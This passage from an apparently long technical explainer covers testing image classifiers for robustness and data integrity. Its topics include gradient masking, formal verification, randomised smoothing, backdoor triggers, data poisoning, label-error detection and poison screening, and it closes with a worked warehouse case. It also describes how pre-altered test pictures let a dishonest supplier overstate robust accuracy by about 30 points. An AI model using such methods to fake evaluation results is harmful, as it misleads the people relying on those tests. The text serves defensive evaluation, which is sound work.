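| Poisoned, MART, budget 14/255 | 57.10% | 53.82% | 47.67% |

AutoAugment seems to repair part of the damage under the 20-step attack, with a gain of 2.6 points, but the gain disappears under AutoAttack. MART scores about a point higher than ordinary adversarial training under the 20-step attack and about a point lower under AutoAttack. A tester who compared scores from different attacks could make a worse mistake and judge the poisoned network more robust than the clean one, because the poisoned network scores 47.93% under a one-step attack while the clean network scores 46.99% under AutoAttack.

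Adding attack steps doesn't help if the gradient gives no useful direction, a problem known as *gradient masking*. For example, a model might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the picture. A minute change to a value almost never affects the rounded result, so the calculated gradient is zero and the attack makes no progress. The model is still vulnerable, because an attacker who can change each value by up to 8 can push about half of them across a rounding threshold, and rounding turns each of those changes into a jump of 32.

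*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the general condition behind such failures. An attack works by improving some measurable quantity, usually the loss, but it makes progress only if this also brings the image closer to a point where the model's answer changes. The theory also explains why adversarial examples made for a substitute model, even by a very strong attack, may fail on the model under test. A direction that works on the substitute may not work on the other model. Testers who lack access to the model's parameters and rely on such examples should therefore be cautious about a good score.

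Mądry and colleagues observed that an attacker with a budget of more than half the brightness range can turn every picture into the same grey. With ten equally common classes, no model can then have a robust accuracy above 10%, so an attack that leaves the measured accuracy at 40% with that budget isn't working properly. An attack that passes this check may still be weak at small budgets.

### What a formal proof covers

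Formal verification closes the gap that weak attacks leave. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) points out that attack-based testing can show where a model fails but can't guarantee that it is safe within the tested limit. A verifier, which is a program that searches for a proof, tries to provide that guarantee. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a collection of test problems for verifiers, defines each problem by a network $f$, an input $x_0$, a label $y$ and a budget ε. The verifier has to prove that

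$$f(x_0+\delta)=y \quad\text{for every } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

It may find a proof, find a change that breaks the property, or give up. The share of pictures with a proof is the *certified accuracy*. If the proofs are sound and all figures refer to the same network, pictures and budget, then

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

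A model can have low certified accuracy and still be robust. Many verifiers replace the network's calculations with simpler, conservative approximations, and according to the 2024 survey, the resulting bounds can be too loose to be useful.

Verifiers can also be faulty. *SoundnessBench* tests for this using networks with deliberately planted adversarial examples that common attacks are unlikely to find. If a verifier claims to have proved robustness for an input that has a planted adversarial example, it must be wrong. Because attacks can miss these examples, a failed attack should not count as a proof of robustness.

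For large networks, the most successful method has been *randomised smoothing*, according to Moon, An and Song (2021) in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*. It classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a large majority, a mathematical argument guarantees that it can't change within a certain distance of the original picture. The guarantee applies to this combined classifier, not the original network, so it doesn't contradict the finding that random noise rarely reveals that a network is fragile. In practice the tester estimates the majority from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

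None of these methods checks whether $y$ is the true class. For example, the ImageNet photograph of a sidewinder is labelled "Saharan horned viper". If a network has learned the same confusion from its training labels, a verifier may prove that it classifies the photograph as "Saharan horned viper" for every change within the budget. The photograph then adds to the certified accuracy, although the verifier has proved that a mistake is stable. A proof for one picture also doesn't cover the next picture from the camera. To draw conclusions about new pictures, the developer has to treat the certified pictures as a sample, with the usual margin of error.

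### Changes outside the budget

Attacks and proofs cover only the changes the tester allows. The backdoor in Khan and Abusaqer's digit experiments responded to a small white square in a corner that is normally black. The square changes those pixels by up to 255 brightness steps, while a test at 8/255 allows a change of at most 8. A network could pass the test on every picture and still give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the square appears.

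The tester could allow large changes to a few pixels instead of small changes to all of them. That would cover some triggers, but the tester would have to guess their size, and a trigger might also be a pair of glasses or a faint pattern over the whole picture. Tao and colleagues add that most backdoor attacks rely on wrong labels, whereas their own poison alters only the pictures, so a defence against one may fail against the other.

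Realistic changes can fall outside the budget too. If clouds darken a scene by 30 steps, the change in every pixel exceeds the budget, although a person would hardly notice. The 2024 survey describes a method that alters a photograph's content in detailed, realistic ways while keeping its class, so that testers can look for failures under such changes.

### Robustness tests on altered pictures

The remaining danger is that someone has altered the pictures before the test starts. Zhou and colleagues showed that such pictures can produce a falsely high robust accuracy. Moon and colleagues had already developed a similar technique, but to protect people who upload photographs from an attacker who intercepts and alters the files.

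Their method looks for a picture close to the original whose classification stays the same under any further change within the budget. In effect, it moves the picture away from the boundaries between classes. The table shows how this affected adversarially trained networks. "Length" is the total length of the change.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack, original pictures | Under AutoAttack, altered pictures |
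|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 86.7% | 51.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 90.9% | 71.2% | 83.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 56.2% | 27.5% | 47.1% |
| ImageNet, length 3.0 | 55.0% | 27.6% | 43.3% |

The method makes the network's existing answer more stable, whether that answer is right or wrong, so it doesn't need the true labels and barely changes clean accuracy. A dishonest supplier could use it to overstate a network's robustness by 30 points while reporting clean accuracy truthfully. Checking the clean accuracy on a trusted set would not reveal the deception.

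A formal proof doesn't solve this problem either. For networks with randomised smoothing, the alterations raised certified accuracy from 55.6% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.7% to 27.9% on ImageNet. The guarantees are valid for the altered pictures, but the pictures the system receives after deployment are closer to the classifier's decision boundaries.

A suspicious tester might try to undo the alteration. Moon and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows exactly how their method works and tries to reconstruct the original pictures. The reconstruction worked well when the method had started from the original picture, but when it had started from a random point nearby, about 80% of the reconstructions were roughly as far from the originals as the alteration budget allowed.

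More recent work makes the technique more practical. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports changes that survive JPEG compression and improve both clean and robust accuracy, even for models that weren't used to make them. *Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) continues this research and mentions a version with certified protection. These results make it more plausible that someone without access to a competent model could prepare images that raise its scores in both tests. Because these defences were tested on working models, they don't show that the same could be done for a ruined network.

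## Checking the data and accepting or rejecting the model

Suppose a client requires 94% accuracy, a classifier has scored 94.4% on 10,000 verification pictures, and nobody is sure where the data came from. The classifier got 9,440 pictures right and needed 9,400, so 41 more mistakes would have made it fail. Even a comparatively clean verification set can contain more than 41 wrong labels, and an attacker could hide 41 mistakes by altering 41 pictures. Sampling error alone means the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 93.95% to 94.85%.

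A developer can still reach a sensible decision by checking the data and the model in a fixed order. Researchers have measured how well some of the steps work, mainly data screening and formal guarantees. The value of the other steps is inferred from the experiments described so far.

### Records and separate verification pictures

The first step is to record, for every batch of training pictures, who took them, which camera or website they came from, and who labelled them. These records don't detect damage by themselves, but a developer needs them to compare errors by source or to remove one bad batch and keep the rest. They are much easier to make during collection than afterwards. A dishonest supplier can falsify them, and a web address doesn't show who altered a picture before uploading it.

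The verification pictures should come from a different source than the training pictures, ideally from the cameras that the finished system will use. The people who label them should see neither the training labels nor a model's suggestions. These precautions expose flaws that would appear in both the training and verification sets if a single collection were split between them. Most of the work is labelling. At ten seconds per label, two people who each label the same 10,000 pictures need about 56 hours in total, and a third person has to settle their disagreements.

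Comparing independent labels doesn't reveal a mistake that every annotator makes. If two annotators both take a sidewinder for a horned viper, their labels will agree. For classes that look alike, the developer needs an expert or information from outside the picture, such as a delivery record that names a bottle's manufacturer.

### A checksum before training ends

A checksum is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one pixel by one brightness step gives a completely different cryptographic checksum, so the developer can tell later whether anyone has altered the verification pictures. The label file needs a checksum too. Computing the checksums takes minutes at most, but the developer has to store them where neither the supplier nor the people training the model can replace them.

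The timing matters because Tao and colleagues tuned their hypocritical examples to each finished model. If the developer finalizes the files before the model's final parameters exist, nobody can tune the pictures to those parameters. This is an inference from the design of the 2022 study, which did not test checksums.

A checksum can't reveal alterations or wrong labels that were already in the data when the developer recorded it. Tao and colleagues note that future attackers might compute the alterations before training, using another model. An earlier release of the same classifier would be an obvious choice.

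The files must also stay secret. Anyone who can see the verification pictures while training the model can add them to the training set. The network will then memorise them, and the checksums will still match.

### Screening for static and wrong labels

Random pixels are the easiest flaw to find. Besides opening a few hundred files, the developer can spend a few minutes running a short program that measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. The average difference is about 85 brightness steps in uniform static, a third of the range, and far smaller in most photographs. The program may also flag photographs of gravel or foliage, and it will miss faint noise and camera traces.

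A common automatic method for finding wrong labels is *confident learning*, which Northcutt and colleagues used on public test sets. The developer divides the data into parts and trains a model on all but one of them, leaving out a different part each time, so that every picture gets class probabilities from a model that did not train on it. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes the next step, which is to set a threshold for each class, usually the average probability that the models give the class on pictures with that label. A picture labelled "dog" counts as a likely cat if "cat" is the most probable of the classes whose thresholds it passes. These counts give an estimate of the number of wrong labels, and people then review the most suspicious pictures.

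The method can work well. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested it on 5,000 training pictures from several versions of CIFAR-10 with random or human labelling errors. The method's estimates were between 70% and 101% of the true error rate, and 92% to 97% of the pictures it flagged were mislabelled. On a version of CIFAR-100 where people had mislabelled 41.3% of the pictures, it estimated 34.7%. This took four additional training runs. The paper's own method examines only the finished model, but it estimated 19.2% on the same CIFAR-100 labels.

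Results on document images were much worse. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that a review of 40,000 test pages found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of them. Confident learning estimated the share at between 2.0% and 6.0%, depending on which of eleven models supplied the probabilities. With its default settings, it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. A simpler rule, which flags every page whose label differs from the model's answer, found 24% to 38% of them, but roughly half of its flags were false alarms. The models may have learned some of the same mistakes from their training labels.

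False alarms matter most when few labels are wrong. Confident learning flagged 275 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set, but Northcutt and colleagues' reviewers rejected the labels of only 54. For ImageNet, they rejected the labels of 2,916 of the 5,440 flagged pictures they checked. The 221 false alarms in CIFAR-10 were about 2.2% of the correctly labelled pictures. At that rate, a set of 10,000 pictures with 2,000 wrong labels would produce only about 180 false alarms.

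Many of the false alarms were unusual pictures, such as a cropped part of a sewing machine or a runway seen from inside an airplane. A developer who deletes every flagged picture will therefore lose rare examples that the network needs. Human review avoids this and is practical, since five opinions on each of 275 pictures require 1,375 judgements, compared with 50,000 for the whole test set.

### Screening for poisoned pictures

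Correctly labelled poisoned pictures pass a label review because the label matches the object. Confident learning doesn't help either if its models are trained on the poisoned set. When the perturbations predict the labels throughout the set, the models will predict the given labels even for pictures held out of training.

A model trained on trusted pictures might catch more of the poisoned ones. In Nakkiran's experiment, ordinary adversarial perturbations fooled a second network about half the time. The trusted model's predictions might therefore differ from the labels of about half the pictures poisoned in this way, far more than its usual error rate of 5% or 6%. This is an inference. The test would also miss perturbations that strengthen the correct class.

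Closer inspection by people is unreliable. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators examined pictures from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had altered pixels but correct labels.

A program can detect some of the poisons that lower accuracy. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) found that the perturbations from four attacks were almost *linearly separable*, which means that a weighted sum of the pixel values is nearly enough to tell the classes apart. A linear classifier can't come close to fitting ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so an excellent fit suggests poisoning. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) applies this test with simple networks, and reports that one simple classifier correctly classified 49,963 of 50,000 pictures perturbed by up to 8/255.

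The test is fast and needs no trusted pictures, but passing it proves little. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) reports that perturbations can work without being linearly separable.

Han and colleagues use a small set of pictures that experts have examined closely. For CIFAR-10 it consists of two clean pictures from each class and two confirmed poisons, 22 in all. A network trained on CIFAR-100 turns every picture into a list of 256 numbers, arranged so that pictures of the same class get similar lists. For each unexamined picture $i$, the method then calculates

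$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between picture $i$ and examined picture $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if picture $j$ is a confirmed poison and 0 if it is clean. A larger $\tau$ gives more weight to the most similar examined pictures. The method removes picture $i$ if $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5.

Han and colleagues first tested this on attacks that make a network misclassify one chosen test picture. Each poisoned set contained 500 poisons among 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The method found more than 480 of them on average, and the attacks then succeeded in at most one of 20 trials. It removed 769 to 995 pictures in total, of which 35% to 51% were clean. On Tiny-ImageNet it found only 126 of 250 poisons, but the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. Training the CIFAR-100 network took about half an hour, and screening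 50,000 pictures took four minutes.

Backdoors were harder to remove. In the next table, "success" means the share, among pictures containing the trigger, that the network assigned to the attacker's class.

| Backdoor | Success before cleaning | Success after cleaning | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 95.2% | 92.8% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
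| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

Cleaning can also lower accuracy. For one of the single-picture attacks, clean accuracy fell from about 95% to about 90%, so the model would fail a 94% requirement. The removal of pictures probably does not explain the whole drop, because accuracy fell just as far with another defence that removed only about 200. The retraining may also have contributed.

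A more basic limitation is that the method needs confirmed poisons. If inspectors confirm none in the examined set, $\hat g_i$ is zero for every picture. The method can clean a set the developer knows to be poisoned, but it can't show whether an unfamiliar set is poisoned. If 1% of the pictures are poisoned and inspectors recognise 14% of those, they will have to examine about 1,400 pictures to find two poisons.

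The method's results also depend on how the clean examples are chosen. When Han and colleagues drew them at random instead of equally from each class, the method removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures. They did not test the method with wrongly certified examples, poisons designed to look unlike one another, or poison that lowers overall accuracy.

### A comparison model trained on trusted data

A developer can also test a doubtful source by training one network on trusted pictures and another on an equal number of doubtful ones, then testing both on the trusted verification set. The numbers must be equal because a smaller training set lowers accuracy by itself. Both networks should be of the same type as the final model, since a poison that badly damages some types barely affects others.

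Data from different sources must stay separate during checking. Fowl and colleagues' poison no longer ruined a network once even a fifth of the training pictures were clean, so anyone who trained only on the mixture could easily have missed the poison.

The developer should then compare errors by class and, where the records allow it, by source or camera, since the overall score can hide a failure in one group. Listing the classes that each network confuses also helps. If the doubtful network often mistakes one class for another and the trusted network doesn't, the cause may be systematic mislabelling or poisoning that pushes the first class towards the second.

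The comparison requires two training runs and enough trusted pictures to make it useful, which is modest for a small image classifier. It can raise a false alarm when the sources simply show different things, such as when web pictures look unlike those from the system's own cameras. It can also miss a source that is only partly poisoned, and it won't reveal backdoors or attacks on single pictures.

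### Retaking and processing verification pictures

If someone has altered the verification files, new photographs of the same objects won't contain the alteration. The developer can retake a few hundred pictures and check whether the model does much worse on the new ones. Light and camera angle also change the score, so it's best to also retake some pictures whose origin is certain, for comparison. Retaking is slow, and impossible for most pictures from the web. An alteration on the object itself, such as a sticker on a road sign, will appear in the new photograph too.

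This test can reveal only large-scale tampering. If an attacker has altered 41 of 10,000 pictures, a random sample of 500 will contain about two of them.

Processing the files takes less work. The developer can recompress the pictures, shift them by one pixel or blur them slightly, which may remove alterations that depend on exact pixel values. But processing also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, and it doesn't remove every alteration. The changes in *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing* withstand JPEG compression, and blurring did little against Fowl and colleagues' training perturbations. A large drop in accuracy after processing is a reason to investigate, but a stable score is only weak evidence that the files are untouched.

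### What formal guarantees can cover

Some researchers try to prove how much damage poisoned training data could do. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, formulate this as a single optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\tilde D\,\in\,T(D)} J(\tilde\theta)\quad\text{where}\quad \tilde\theta=M(\tilde D).$$

$D$ is the original training set and $T(D)$ contains every version of it the attacker could produce. $M$ is the training procedure and $J$ measures the damage, for example by counting wrong answers on a test set. Each training example has a yes-or-no variable that records whether the attacker changed it, and the formulas include every step of training.

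Each attack the solver finds shows that the damage can be at least that large. The solver also calculates an upper limit that no attack can exceed. When the largest damage found equals this limit, it is the exact worst case. If time runs out first, the limit is still valid but may be far above the true worst case.

So far the method works only on tiny problems. Sosnin and colleagues used models with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. In one test with 100 examples, the solver found the exact worst case within an hour only when the attacker could change at most five labels, which allows about 79 million combinations. One of their models trained in 16 steps, compared with roughly 43,000 for Tao and colleagues' networks. The proof also applies only to one set of starting parameters and one order of the training data, so it doesn't cover a model retrained with different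 random numbers.

Proofs can cover more possible training sets when the model is simpler. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* studies classifiers that apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. Its method checks whether a prediction would stay the same if the developer removed any $n$ of the training examples, which suits someone who already has a doubtful dataset. In 90 seconds, it proved that one handwritten digit would still be classified as a "7" even if the training set contained up to 192 malicious examples. That proof covers about $10^{432}$ possible training sets but only one prediction, and decision trees are a poor substitute for a neural network on photographs. The method may also fail to prove that a safe prediction is safe.

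Sun, Usman and colleagues (2022), in *VPN*, check a trained network for triggers that are small squares with the same pixel values and position in every picture. For each test picture, position and class, a formal verifier determines whether any pixel values in the square would make the network choose that class. If it rules this out for enough pictures, no square of that size can be a trigger that works on nearly the whole test set. The proof doesn't cover other shapes or faint patterns over the whole picture.

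The number of searches grows quickly because the verifier searches every trigger position for every class. A square of 3 by 3 pixels fits into a picture of 24 by 24 pixels in 484 places, so ten classes require 4,840 searches for each picture. The digit networks that Sun and colleagues searched had ten layers of 10 or 20 units. For traffic signs, the verifier needed 85 minutes to find a trigger in a network with 139,515 parameters. That trigger made the network classify more than 30% of the test pictures as "turn right". In a larger network with 494,251 parameters, the same trigger had this effect on 60% of them. A developer might therefore train a small network on the same data as a large one, search the small network for triggers and test those triggers on the large one.

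Finding a trigger doesn't prove that someone poisoned the data. Sun and colleagues also found one in networks trained on clean digits, and it made those networks classify 57.3% and 68.2% of the pictures as "2". Their search accepted any trigger that worked on just one of 16 pictures, so it could find triggers that relied on a network's ordinary fragility. The published algorithm treats a search that runs out of time as if it had ruled out a trigger, so a negative result is a proof only if every search finished.

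### Release in stages

Altered verification pictures can make a model pass its test, but they can't improve its answers on new pictures after release. The developer can therefore first run the model alongside the existing process, without acting on its answers, and then give it a small share of the work. During both stages, staff label a random sample of incoming pictures without seeing the model's answers. Checking only the pictures on which the model has low confidence would miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

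If altered pictures make a model with 85% accuracy appear to meet a 94% requirement, 200 fresh labels will usually reveal the shortfall. Smaller shortfalls take longer to detect, since even 2,000 labels leave a margin of error of about one percentage point. The developer should decide in advance which result will stop the release, and keep the old process ready.

Rare attacks can still go undetected. If one picture in 10,000 contains a backdoor trigger, a sample of 2,000 has an 18% chance of including at least one. An attacker can also wait until the trial period is over before attacking.

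### A case from start to finish

All the figures in this example are illustrative. A warehouse wants a classifier that sorts photographs of returned parcels into ten types of packaging with at least 94% accuracy. A contractor has trained a ResNet-18 on 50,000 pictures, and it scored 94.4% on 10,000 others from the same collection. The warehouse's own cameras took 60% of the pictures in the collection. The rest came from the web through a broker who doesn't know who labelled them.

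The warehouse photographs 20,000 more parcels, 2,000 of each type, and has two employees label them independently. It keeps one half for finding faults and the other for the final decision, records checksums for both, and gives the contractor no access to either. On the first half, the classifier scores 92.6%, with a margin of error of 0.5 percentage points. The warehouse rejects it and looks for the cause.

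Screening finds no static, and a linear classifier fits the broker's pictures no better than the warehouse's own. Confident learning flags 1,500 training pictures as possibly mislabelled. Reviewers find that 800 of these do have wrong labels, including 600 padded envelopes labelled "plastic bag", all from the broker. Such a consistent mistake may have misled the screening models too, so staff check all 4,000 of the broker's pictures in those two classes. They find 1,200 mislabelled envelopes, twice as many as confident learning found.

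The contractor trains a comparison model on the warehouse's 30,000 training pictures alone, then retrains the classifier on the whole set with corrected labels. The table shows accuracy on the first half of the new photographs.

| Training data | Padded envelopes | Other nine types | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures, original labels | 78.2% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| Warehouse pictures only | 92.5% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
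| All pictures, corrected labels | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The comparison model also misses the requirement, probably because it was trained on fewer pictures, but it is not especially bad at classifying envelopes. This suggests that the label errors caused the original failure. The contractor's verification pictures had the same errors, so verification counted the first classifier's answers as correct when they repeated those errors.

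The retrained classifier scores 94.6% on the previously unused second half, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. Staff retake 500 of these photographs. The classifier gets 473 of the originals and 470 of the retakes right, so there is no sign of large-scale tampering.

None of these checks rules out a backdoor in the broker's pictures, and a ResNet-18 is far too large for the exact proofs. The warehouse accepts the classifier anyway, because a parcel in the wrong bin does little harm. If the classifier opened a security gate, the same evidence would justify rejecting it until there were enough trusted pictures to train without the broker's.

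The warehouse first uses the model on one of its 20 sorting lines, and will stop using it if the whole margin of error around its measured accuracy falls below 94%. After a month, the model has classified 1,886 of 2,000 randomly chosen parcels correctly, which is 94.3% with a margin of error of one percentage point. The warehouse then extends the model to the other lines, keeps labelling a random sample every month, and replaces the broker's pictures as its own collection grows.
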